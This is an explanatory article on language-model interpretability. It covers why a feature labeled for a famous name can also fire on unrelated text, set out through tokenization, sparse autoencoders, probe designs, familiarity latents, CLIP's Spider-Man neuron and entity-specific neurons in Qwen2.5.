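# Why one feature in a language model can respond to a famous name and to unrelated text

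## What a feature is and what it means for one to fire

In research on the internals of language models, a feature is a learned unit that becomes active on some pieces of text and stays at zero on the rest. Researchers study features to find out which parts of a network process which material, and they usually give each feature they examine a short description. Many of these descriptions name a person. Suppose a feature is labeled "Michael Jordan, the basketball player". Most of the text that activates it fits the label, such as match reports, histories of the Chicago Bulls and advertisements for shoes. But it also becomes active on a news story about the kingdom of Jordan, and on a few letters in the middle of the word "fjords" in a travel guide. Researchers need to know what kind of unit the feature is and what its activity measures before they can tell whether the model, the research method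 or the label is responsible for the mismatch.

### Tokens and names

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token corresponds to one row of a table of numbers called the embedding matrix (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*). That row is a vector, often thousands of numbers long, and the model starts from it at that token's position in the text.

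Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Frequent strings become single tokens, and rare strings stay in pieces. A surname that appears in thousands of news stories will probably get its own token, while an obscure surname is split into fragments that also appear in unrelated words. In non-Latin scripts, a token can be smaller than a letter. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Arabic character that the tokenizer splits into two tokens.

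Byte-pair encoding counts strings regardless of what they refer to. Bush, Gates, Jobs and Swift are surnames and also ordinary English words, which look identical to the surnames when capitalized at the start of a sentence. "Jordan" is a surname, a first name, a river and a country, and all these uses help make the string frequent enough to get its own token. Strings that aren't names can also have unrelated uses. Bricken and colleagues mention "CAT", which occurs in DNA sequences as well as in text about animals, and "die", which is an article in German and a verb in English.

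The basketball player and the kingdom therefore start out as the same row of the table, so the model has to use the surrounding text to tell them apart.

### The residual stream and its neurons

At every position, the model carries a vector called the residual stream through its layers. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it twice. First an attention block brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, processes each position by itself. Ferrando and colleagues write both steps as additions, so the stream is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts this total into probabilities for the next token.

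In models that write text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In "the Bulls drafted Jordan", the stream at "Jordan" can therefore contain information about basketball from "Bulls". When a text opens with "Jordan scored 38 points", there are no earlier words to draw on, so a feature that fires on "Jordan" is responding to the spelling and the default associations the model learned for it in training.

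A neuron is one channel of a feed-forward block. It has a reading vector w, an activation function f and a writing vector v. On a token whose residual stream is x, its activation is

a = f(w · x + b)

The product w · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a large number when x points in much the same direction as w. The number b is a bias that raises or lowers the bar; Ferrando and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama leave it out. The simplest common choice for f is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron then adds a times v to the residual stream. It fires on a token when a is above zero, or above some threshold that the researcher states. (Llama and many later models multiply two readings of the stream together, so an activation can also be strongly negative, but there is still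 one number per neuron per token, and it still scales one writing vector.)

Made-up numbers show how such a unit could behave like the one in the illustration. Suppose the spelling "Jordan" contributes 2 to w · x, earlier talk of basketball contributes 3, and b is −1. The neuron's activation is then 4 on the player's name in a match report, 1 on the kingdom's name, and 2 on basketball talk without the name, so it fires in all three cases. If b were −4, it would fire only in the first. Because the activation adds different kinds of evidence together, nobody can tell from its value alone whether the spelling or the topic supplied it.

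The activation function f gives a mathematical reason to look at neurons one at a time. If f were missing, an engineer could rotate the feed-forward block's internal vector and undo the rotation at the next step without changing the output, so no single channel would be special. Because f acts on each channel separately, the same rotation would generally change the output, even if it were undone afterward. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to have individual meanings.

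### Sparse autoencoders

But many neurons in early studies made little sense to the people who looked at them. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a different unit, called a latent. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on recorded activations of a small language model to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The language model had 512 neurons in its single feed-forward layer, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents.

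The mathematics takes two lines. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with the symbols simplified, they are:

sᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

The first line is the encoder. For latent i, it compares the activation vector x with a reading vector eᵢ and returns a strength sᵢ, which is zero on most tokens. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's writing vector dᵢ by its strength, then adds the results and a constant c to get x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training penalises both the gap between x and x̂ and the total strength of the latents, and the second penalty pushes most latents to zero on any token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On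 average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the copy accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original. The dictionary doesn't capture the rest, so the latents' labels don't describe it.

A latent's encoder vector determines when it fires, and a separate decoder vector determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated the 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model. In a comment published with their paper, he reported that the median cosine similarity between the two vectors was only 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A value of 1 would mean they had the same direction. Nanda's explanation is that the encoder has to detect a concept without confusing it with similar ones, so its best direction points somewhat away from theirs, while the decoder has to reproduce the direction the model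 itself uses for the concept, regardless of similar concepts.

For a name feature, then, evidence about what it writes does not settle what it fires on, or the reverse. A latent could fire on every "Jordan", including the country, and still write a direction that later layers treat as the basketball player. Templeton and colleagues tested the effect of a Golden Gate Bridge latent by fixing its strength at ten times the highest value they had observed, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence about what the latent writes. They measured separately how often it fires on text about something else.

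A neuron is part of the model, whereas a latent belongs to a network that researchers add afterwards, and the model runs without it. Researchers currently use both. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists sparse autoencoders for recent open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Interest in neurons has also returned. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and uses neurons directly to trace how a model computes its output.

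### Polysemantic features and polysemous words

Interpretability researchers call a feature polysemantic when it responds to two or more concepts that no single description covers. In the Jordan example, this is easy to confuse with polysemy, the linguistic term for a word having several meanings. A feature that fires every time the token "Jordan" appears, and on nothing else, is not polysemantic even though the name can refer to several things, because the token itself fully describes what the feature responds to.

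Bricken and colleagues found the reverse case in the one-layer model of 2023, a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages with which a browser asks for a web page). No ambiguous word connects these. The model was tiny and the methods are now dated, so the example is little evidence of how common such neurons are in current systems. But it shows what people meant by "polysemanticity" when the term spread. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had defined it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) as the packing of many unrelated concepts into one neuron.

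Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one proposed cause of it. Superposition is the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for distinguishing the two, and notes that neuroscientists were discussing the degree of polysemanticity in biological neurons as early as the 1960s.

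The phrase "no single description" is the weak part of the definition, because someone may later find a better description. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes this point in an October 2026 essay quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*. He concludes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". His example is a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses in Base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) and on some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

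*Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, in IBTimes UK, reports an objection from Nanda, who now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, that the essay sets too loose a standard for a single meaning. The "pr" neuron is a good reason not to give up on a puzzling list too early, but Nanda's worry is also fair, because a sufficiently vague description will cover almost anything. "Things to do with Jordan" covers the player and the kingdom, and could be stretched to cover the fjords. If the description were right, the feature should also fire on Amman, the capital, and on Air Jordan shoes. If it stays at zero on those, the description connects the examples but doesn't explain when the feature fires.

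### How people inspect a feature

Researchers usually inspect a feature by running the model over a large body of text and recording the feature's activation on every token. They then read the passages around the highest activations, with the tokens shaded by strength. The feature then gets a label, which another language model now usually writes.

Templeton and colleagues illustrate their latents for famous people with passages picked from the 20 texts that activate each one most strongly. All five passages they print for Richard Feynman, the physicist, contain his surname, once misspelled as "Feynmann". A latent for the man and a latent for the spelling of his name would both produce such a list. One passage for Margaret Thatcher is more informative, because the visible part describes "her" entering Downing Street without naming her.

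A feature's label can hide the same ambiguity or accidentally expose it. On Neuronpedia, a latent from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has two labels from two different language models. One, "words related to cleaning or clearing", describes a meaning, and the other, "instances of the word 'clean' or its variations", describes a string. Both labels fit most sentences containing "clean", but only the first fits "scrub the floor" and only the second fits "a clean break".

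A list of the strongest texts also leaves out most of a feature's range. In the 2023 model, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, and one latent's strongest activations suggested that it fired almost only on that script. Arabic accounted for 98% of the tokens with an activation above 5, but only 25% of those where the latent was barely active and 81% of all the tokens it fired on. Whether the latent counts as a clean detector of Arabic script depends a good deal on where the researcher sets the threshold for firing. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Golden Gate Bridge latent, whose weak activations included other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest that the strength may reflect the model's confidence, that the latent may respond faintly to related ideas, or that the autoencoder may have separated the concepts badly. They also expect very weak activations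 to matter little, since large ones have the most effect on the model's behavior.

That is reasonable for studying what drives the output, but less so for checking whether a label is true, because a feature can seem to have one meaning at the top of its range and have several lower down. Bricken and colleagues say that this happened with many neurons. For their comparison, they divided each feature's range into 11 equal bands and drew examples from all of them. One of the researchers then scored the examples without knowing whether they came from a neuron or a latent. The work was slow, and the scores cover only 162 neurons and latents.

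## Five different things a "famous name" feature can be

Suppose that all the strongest texts for a feature mention Taylor Swift. (Her surname makes a better test case than Jordan, because it is also an ordinary English word.) At least five kinds of feature could have produced that list, and each follows a different rule for when it fires:

- An entity feature fires when the text refers to Taylor Swift, whatever words it uses, and on nothing else.
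- A string feature fires on a particular token or spelling, such as "Swift", whatever it refers to.
- A category feature fires on every member of a group she belongs to, such as pop singers, celebrities or surnames.
- A familiarity feature fires on any name the model knows, whether it belongs to a singer, a city or a film.
- A mixture fires on two or more kinds of text that no single description covers, for example Taylor Swift and HTTP requests.

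Activations come in degrees and few features follow any rule exactly, so in practice researchers ask which rule predicts the firings best.

Researchers have found good candidates for entity features. Anthropic describes features in Claude 3 Sonnet for people such as the chemist Rosalind Franklin, which respond to images of the person and to the name or a description in many languages. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports single neurons in the open model Qwen2.5 that keep responding to one entity under several spellings.

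A feature's label often doesn't show which kind of feature it is. On Neuronpedia, a latent from the first layer of Google's Gemma 2B is labeled "names of famous people, specifically focusing on surnames", which describes a category. But the tokens its writing vector promotes most are "enson" and "ensen", the endings of names like Stevenson and Jensen. That looks more like a string feature, although the latent fires on about one token in 310, which is probably too often for those two endings alone.

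A GPT-2 Small latent on Neuronpedia has the label "references to famous individuals or entities", but it mostly promotes "Clown", "clown" and "Joker". It fires on about one token in 100,000, far less often than web text mentions famous people, so the label is almost certainly too broad.

### Six probes

Researchers can separate some of these cases by writing texts that each change one thing about the mention. Six possible changes are an alias, a misspelling, the name in another script, a description without the name, another person or thing with the same name, and the same string used as a common word. The table gives the behavior that follows from each rule, with one example of each kind of feature. "Silent" means the activation stays at zero.

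| Feature | Alias ("Tay-Tay") | Misspelling ("Taylor Swfit") | Another script ("Тейлор Свифт") | Description ("the singer who made *Folklore*") | Another bearer (Jonathan Swift) | Common word ("Swift" in the headline "Voters Demand Swift Action") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: Taylor Swift | fires | fires | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| String: "Swift" | silent | silent or weak | silent | silent | fires | fires |
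| Category: pop singers | fires | fires | fires | fires | silent, as he was not a singer | silent |
| Familiarity: any known name | fires if the model knows the nickname | usually silent | fires if the model knows the name in that script | probably silent, as there is no name | fires | silent |
| Mixture: Taylor Swift and HTTP requests | fires | fires | fires | fires | silent | silent |

Three of the five rows have the same entries. The probes pick out string features and familiarity features well, but they can't tell a feature for Taylor Swift from one for pop singers in general, or from one that also fires on HTTP requests. To rule out the category, the researcher has to try other members of it, such as Adele. To rule out the mixture, they have to read a random sample of everything the feature fires on, because all six probes are about the name and the rest of the mixture lies elsewhere.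 (Other mixtures would produce other rows. One that combined Taylor Swift with the adjective would fire on the headline.)

The misspelling has to change the string being tested. "Tailor Swift" would be a poor probe for a "Swift" feature because it leaves the surname intact. The probe for the common word needs some context before the word, because an entity feature could reasonably fire on "Swift" at the start of a text, before "action" makes the meaning clear.

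A feature can also fail a probe because of a limitation in the model. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) documents cases where language models fail to match the same entity across two scripts. If the model doesn't connect "Тейлор Свифт" with Taylor Swift, a feature that doesn't activate on the Cyrillic name may still be the model's best representation of her.

Whether a latent separates a name from the common word also depends on its layer. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested whether latents distinguish the meanings of one word, and found that deeper layers and the attention blocks contribute to the distinction. A latent near the input could therefore fail the common-word probe because the model has not yet separated the meanings of "Swift" at that layer. The paper also found that autoencoders with a better balance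 between accurate reconstruction and few active latents did not necessarily separate meanings better.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found clear examples of familiarity features in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the model complete facts about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this sorting is rough, because a model can guess some attributes of an entity it knows nothing about.

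They then ran the model on prompts containing these names and recorded which sparse autoencoder latents fired on the last token of each name. Every latent received a separation score:

s = (share of known entities on which it fires) − (share of unknown entities on which it fires)

For example, a latent that fired on 80% of the known players and 5% of the unknown ones would score 0.75 for players. The researchers computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and kept the lowest of the four, so a latent that fired only on famous basketball players would score poorly. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. They chose the latent with the highest remaining score as the "known entity" latent, then repeated the procedure with the two shares swapped to find an "unknown entity" latent. The best latents of both kinds were in the middle layers.

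The known latent fires on Michael Jordan, LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The unknown latent fires on "Michael Joordan", an invented player called Wilson Brown, "the city of Anthon" and "20 Angry Men". An entity feature should still recognize Jordan when his name is misspelled, but one extra letter is enough to make the unknown latent fire instead. The film pair makes a string feature unlikely, because both titles end in "Angry Men".

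These are chosen illustrations, so the larger tests matter more. The researchers collected 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. In the smaller Gemma model, which has about 2 billion parameters, the unknown latent fired on 53% of the titles and the known latent on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and 76% and 13.4% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown latent fired more often in all three models, but in the smaller Gemma it still missed almost half of the new songs. Some of the misses may not be errors, because new songs often reuse old titles or everyday phrases.

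A simpler explanation would be that the latents measure how predictable a token is, since the end of a famous name is easier to predict from its beginning than the end of an invented one. *Do I Know This Entity?* tests this in its appendices on ordinary web text and finds almost no correlation between the latents' activations and the probability the model had given to the token. The largest correlation for any latent in the three models was 0.067. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the known latent in the smaller Gemma fires on only 0.6% of tokens, so even a strong relationship within names could almost disappear in a correlation over all text. A comparison restricted to the last tokens of names would have been a better test.

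### Steering refusals and hallucinations

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect what the model writes. They used steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's writing vector d to the residual stream x:

x ← x + αd

They set α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the stream vector. They added it at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question, and asked 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, but they put the questions to the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer.

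With the unknown latent turned up, the smaller Gemma refused almost every question for all four types. Turning up the known latent reduced refusals only slightly. The researchers also altered the model so that no component could write in the unknown latent's direction, and refusals fell sharply. For comparison, they repeated the steering with ten randomly chosen latents.

Turning up either latent also changed individual answers. The chat model normally gives LeBron James's birthplace as Akron, Ohio, but with the unknown latent turned up it replied that it couldn't provide personal details. It normally declines to say when Wilson Brown was born. With the known latent turned up, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

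Attention seems to be part of the mechanism. Certain attention heads in later layers copy facts about an entity, such as a player's team, from its name to the position where the model produces its answer. These heads put more weight on the names of known entities than on those of unknown ones. Steering with the unknown latent lowered that weight, and steering with the known latent raised it. But in the larger Gemma, the best unknown latent lowered it significantly more than a random latent did in only one of ten comparisons.

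The evidence that the known latent prevents refusals is also thin. In Llama 3.1, steering with it did not reduce them. A steering push twice the size of the residual stream is far outside the model's normal range, so it shows what the direction can do but not how much the model relies on it. In one example about a player called Leo Barnhorst, answers began to contain stray characters once α reached 700. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same pair of latents using this distinction between steering and mechanism.

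The word "known" can mislead, because a model can recognise a name without having the facts right. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared famous, obscure and invented names in four Polish language models. It measured how concentrated activity was across all the neurons in a layer, not the activity of any single feature. This measure separated famous names from real but obscure ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But when the models were tested five times on each of 42 famous athletes, the smallest model was right all five times for none of them, and the largest for 19.

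*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) likewise found that some false answers leave internal traces resembling those of correct recall, and that such answers occur mainly with popular subjects. In Llama 3 8B, these false answers made up 14% of the answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

### How a familiarity latent could pass for one person

Suppose a researcher finds the known latent while studying texts about basketball. It fires on "Michael Jordan" in a match report, a biography and a shoe advertisement. It does not fire on "Wilson Brown", a player the researcher invented as a control. It also does not fire on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", which the researcher might take as a sign of precision. "Michael Jordan, the basketball player" is a reasonable label because it fits every text the researcher has read.

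The mistake is using invented and obscure names as controls for a famous one, because they differ from it in familiarity as well as identity. Only another famous name keeps familiarity constant. Testing LeBron James or San Francisco would have exposed the problem.

A list of the texts that activate the feature most strongly might not help either if the text collection is small or mostly about one subject. In a million tokens of general web text, the known latent would fire about 6,000 times, so a reader who looked at 20 of those passages would see about 0.3% of its activity. The firing rate would be a better clue. The latent fires on 0.6% of tokens, or about one in 167, and no single person appears that often in general text.

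An intervention could strengthen the wrong conclusion. If the researcher turned up the unknown latent and asked only about LeBron James, the model would decline to answer, as if it had lost its information about him. The same intervention makes the model decline questions about films and cities, but a researcher who thought they were studying one player would have no reason to ask about those.

### The Spider-Man neuron in CLIP

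The problem is older than sparse autoencoders and also occurs outside language models. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines the image-processing part of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI system that learned to match images with their captions. It describes a neuron that responds to Spider-Man in costume and in drawings. OpenAI reported that the neuron also responds to pictures of spiders and to images of the word "spider". The paper compares it with a human brain cell that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and to her written name.

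According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuron responds to Spider-Man's civilian identity, Peter Parker, and to heroes and villains from the films and comics. So it passes the alias probe, which a string feature for "spider" would fail. But it also fires on the common word "spider" and on the animal, so it isn't an entity feature for the character.

The single concept "spider-themed things" doesn't describe everything that activates the neuron. It covers the animal, the word, the costume and spider-shaped icons, but not Peter Parker out of costume or villains who have nothing to do with spiders.

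Goh and colleagues prefer to think of such neurons as visual versions of a topic, responding most strongly to one subject and more weakly to whatever is associated with it. Their best evidence is a Donald Trump neuron, for which they labeled about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it very strongly (over 30 standard deviations) were related to Trump, and people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly. On this account, the Spider-Man neuron would respond most strongly to the hero and less to his enemies and ordinary spiders.

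The third possibility is a mixture, in which the neuron detects an animal and a comic-book franchise separately. OpenAI calls many CLIP neurons "multi-faceted", meaning they respond to several distinct cases. That could be true of either an association or a mixture.

Association seems the best reading, because everything on the list is closely connected to the character. But the researchers made their detailed plots of activation levels for other neurons, namely the Trump neuron and neurons about regions and mental illness. A similar plot for the Spider-Man neuron could help decide between the accounts. If photographs of tarantulas in a zoology textbook activated it as strongly as the hero did, it would be hard to argue that the neuron centers on him. Nick Cammarata, whose 2026 essay argues that polysemanticity often lies in the observer, worked on the CLIP project and noticed then that what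 some neurons respond to changes abruptly between medium and strong activations. A plot might therefore also show one concept at strong activations and another at weaker ones.

CLIP's image encoder has no tokenizer. It receives spiders, Spider-Man and the written word "spider" as pixels, so a shared token can't explain why one neuron responds to all three. Spelling may still have played a part through the training captions, since people tend to write "spider" in captions for pictures of both the animal and the character.

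Whichever reading is right, this kind of overlap affects what the model does. A finance neuron in CLIP responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and OpenAI used this overlap to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

### What counts as unrelated

Goh and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 CLIP neurons and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. Someone sorting the Spider-Man neuron could call it interpretable or polysemantic, depending on whether they accept "named after" as a connection between a superhero and an animal.

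A famous name and a text that a language model feature responds to can be related by spelling even when their meanings are unrelated. For example, "Jordan", the basketball player's name, shares the letters "jord" with "fjord". Some features do respond to spelling. CLIP has a neuron that detects the ending "-ing", and its activation seems to depend on how many letters would have to change to turn a string into "-ing", regardless of what the word means.

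The choice of what counts as related text can change the result. Suppose a researcher reads 100 passages that activate a feature labeled "Taylor Swift". Of these, 60 mention the singer, 20 mention Jonathan Swift or someone else called Swift, 15 use "swift" as an adjective, and 5 don't contain the word. If related text has to be about the singer, 40 passages are unrelated to the label, but only 5 are if a shared word is enough. Both counts are correct, so researchers have to decide what counts as related before they read the passages, and state it with the result.

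## Evidence for neurons tied to one named entity

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether a single brain cell can stand for a single person. The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about a fictional surgeon who removed the cells that held a patient's memories of his mother and then moved on to "grandmother cells". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, recounts how the term spread in the 1970s, although nobody had settled whether such a cell would respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother. Researchers later recorded from people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and found cells that come fairly close to representing one person. One of the earliest, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, responded to different pictures of the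 actress Jennifer Aniston. Selective cells of this kind respond to about 1–3% of the pictures in an experiment. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, distinguish this sparse coding from a strict pairing of one cell with one person.

### How the search works

Yona and colleagues looked for something similar in language models and found neurons in Qwen2.5 that keep responding to one entity under several spellings. They call these neurons entity cells, and define an entity cell as a neuron whose reading vector responds to text about one entity and whose writing vector adds a representation of that entity to the residual stream.

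The search used 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions derived from Wikidata. The entities were 48 people, 82 places, 6 organizations and 64 others, mostly titles of films and television series. The search covered seven models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The clearest results came from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers and roughly half a million neurons.

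For each entity, the researchers wrote prompts from a template, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". Only the attribute changes between prompts, so a neuron that responds to the name should have a similar activation each time. They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name, the first position where the model has processed the whole name.

Some neurons have much larger activations than others on all text, so the researchers first standardized them:

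z = (a − μ) / σ

Here a is the neuron's activation on the prompt, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". A z of 8 means that the neuron is eight standard deviations above its usual level. Each neuron then gets a stability score for the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

(The published formulas also add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

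For example, a neuron with standardized activations of 8 and 9 on two prompts has a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it scores 72.25 / 0.5 = 144.5. A neuron with activations of 10 and 2 has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, so it scores only 36 / 4 = 9, even though its activation of 10 is the highest of the four. The neuron with the highest score in the model becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

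This formula doesn't compare the entity with other entities. A familiarity neuron, which fires on any famous name, could score well for all 200 entities, because generic prompts that end in words like "in" would not activate it. But the published list gives 197 different neurons for the 200 entities, so one general detector of famous names can't explain the results. String features still could, since different names would also activate different ones.

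The score is also unreliable when there are few prompts, and Yona and colleagues used two per entity. Two activations can be close together by chance. A neuron with activations of 1.00 and 1.01 barely responds to the name, but it scores 202 and would rank above the neuron with 8 and 9. They acknowledge that using two prompts can make the result for an individual entity unstable. Chance can't explain most of their choices, though, because neurons chosen by chance would be spread across all 28 layers, and 99% of the entities have their top neuron in layers 0 to 5.

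Yona and colleagues take this concentration as a sign that the model identifies an entity early. They point out that their search covered every layer and was not restricted to early ones. But the score probably contributed to the result. In early layers, the residual stream at the end of a name contains little information from the rest of the prompt, so an activation there changes little between "The origin of" and "The role of". That makes the standard deviation small and the score high. The two exceptions, in layers 22 and 27, are for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words.

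### Turning a cell down

A high score shows only that a neuron responds steadily to a name. To test whether the model uses the neuron, the researchers multiplied its activation by a number α, which they lowered from 1 to −3. The neuron contributes nothing at α = 0, and at α = −3 it contributes three times its normal output with the sign reversed.

The recall score measures how well the model still recalls facts about the entity. A score of 1.0 is normal recall, and the bottom of the scale is the model's recall when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. For Barack Obama, the top neuron was number 10941 in layer 2. With α at −3, the score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for facts about Donald Trump was 0.996.

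Trump is a good control because he is also a famous American president, so a neuron for famous people or for presidents should have affected answers about both men. The result is also indirect evidence about when the neuron fires. If its activation is close to zero on questions about Trump, multiplying it by −3 leaves it close to zero and changes little.

This is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron. Setting α = 0 would remove the neuron's effect, whereas α = −3 also pushes the residual stream away from Obama. Recall could therefore fail at α = −3 even if it would survive removing the neuron.

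Of the 200 cells, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required a substantial loss for the target entity without a general breakdown of the model. The researchers call these cells trustworthy. Cells for places passed more often than cells for people, at 56 of 82 compared with 26 of 48. Fame did not guarantee a pass, since the cells for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali all failed.

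All 16 cells in layer 0 failed too. Many of them belong to names that end in an ordinary word, such as *Back to the Future*, *Doctor Who* and *Inside Out*. At layer 0, the model has done very little to combine that word with the ones before it, so these neurons may detect only "Future", "Who" and "Out".

A neuron that detects a string of text rather than a person could pass the suppression test if the control had a different name. The neuron for the actor Will Smith passed, but if it detected "Smith", suppressing it could still damage recall about the actor without affecting recall about Trump. The economist Adam Smith would be a better control because he shares only the actor's surname.

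### Turning a cell up

The next experiment is harder to explain with a string feature. Yona and colleagues took the 131 trustworthy cells and replaced the entity's name in each question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the model's internal vector at X to the average for all their entities, so that the model would treat X as an entity but not as any particular one. Then they activated the entity's cell at the same position:

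a = m + α(v − m)

In this formula, m is the neuron's value in the average vector and v is its value when the real name is present. With α = 1, the neuron has its normal value for the entity. If m were 1 and v were 6, setting α to 8 would raise the activation to 41, almost seven times normal. The researchers tried nine values of α between 1 and 200 for each entity and reported the one that worked best.

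An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. The model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly when it saw the real name, and the comparison used those 109. The average vector alone gave 1.8% correct answers. Activating the neuron tied to the entity in the question raised this to 63.3%, or 69 questions, while activating another entity's neuron gave 1.8% again. Using more than one neuron made almost no difference, as 41 of 79 entities passed with a single neuron and 42 passed with more.

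The large difference between 63.3% and 1.8% is good evidence that many of these neurons write information specific to their entity. A neuron that signaled only "this is a famous name" would not help the model choose Michelle over Melania. But the result is optimistic because Yona and colleagues chose the best α for each entity, which they acknowledge and plan to replace with a fixed value in future work. The test also accepts the first token of an answer, so a neuron can pass by merely making related words more likely. A demanding control would activate the neuron for a similar entity, for example Thomas Jefferson's neuron on a question about James Madison.

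The experiment also says little about what else could activate the neuron, because it tests only what the neuron writes.

### Aliases, misspellings and other scripts

Yona and colleagues then repeated the search with variants of each name to see whether the same neuron would rank first. Most of the spellings and phrasings they tried for "Barack Obama" led back to neuron 10941 in layer 2. The variants of "FBI", including the bureau's full name, all led to one neuron in layer 2. Versions of "Paris" in several languages and scripts led to one neuron in layer 1.

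The comparison across scripts is the most informative evidence. "Paris" in Latin letters shares no tokens with the same name in Chinese characters, so a neuron that responded only to the Latin spelling could not rank first for both. Either earlier components have already mapped the two spellings to similar vectors, or the neuron's own reading vector responds to both.

Researchers use a similar test to decide whether a human neuron represents a person or only a certain look. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. Such neurons are a minority even among selective ones. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 neurons each responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 also responded to the written name of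 what the picture showed.

The detailed tests on the language model cover three entities. They correspond to the alias, misspelling and script probes described earlier, but not to the probes that describe the entity without naming it, refer to someone or something else with the same name, or use the same string as a common word. Useful texts for testing neuron 10941 would include "the 44th president", Michelle Obama, and the Japanese city of Obama.

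Those missing probes matter more for other entries on the list. The researchers class "Jordan" as a place, but the prompt "The origin of Jordan" doesn't indicate which Jordan is meant, so the search could easily pick a neuron that responds to the string. The Jordan neuron failed the suppression test, but the neurons for "Paul", "Prince", "Cars" and "Friends", which are also ambiguous, all passed. A neuron that detects the word "cars" might well be necessary for recalling who directed the film *Cars* without being specific to the film.

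### Names that share a cell

The list of cells published by Yona and colleagues contains another clue about what the neurons respond to, although they did not design the list to test this. In three pairs among the 200 entities, both names have the same top neuron. The table, which comes from a reading of the list, compares these with three pairs of related names that have different top neurons.

| Pair of names | Same last word? | Top neurons | Which cells passed the suppression test |
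|---|---|---|---|
| Troy and Helen of Troy | Yes | 17460 in layer 2 for both | Troy only |
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | Yes | 10473 in layer 2 for both | Both |
| Japan and Empire of Japan | Yes | 7726 in layer 1 for both | Both |
| Mexico and New Mexico | Yes | 977 in layer 1 and 10866 in layer 4 | New Mexico only |
| New York and New York City | No | 11260 and 1139, both in layer 1 | New York City only |
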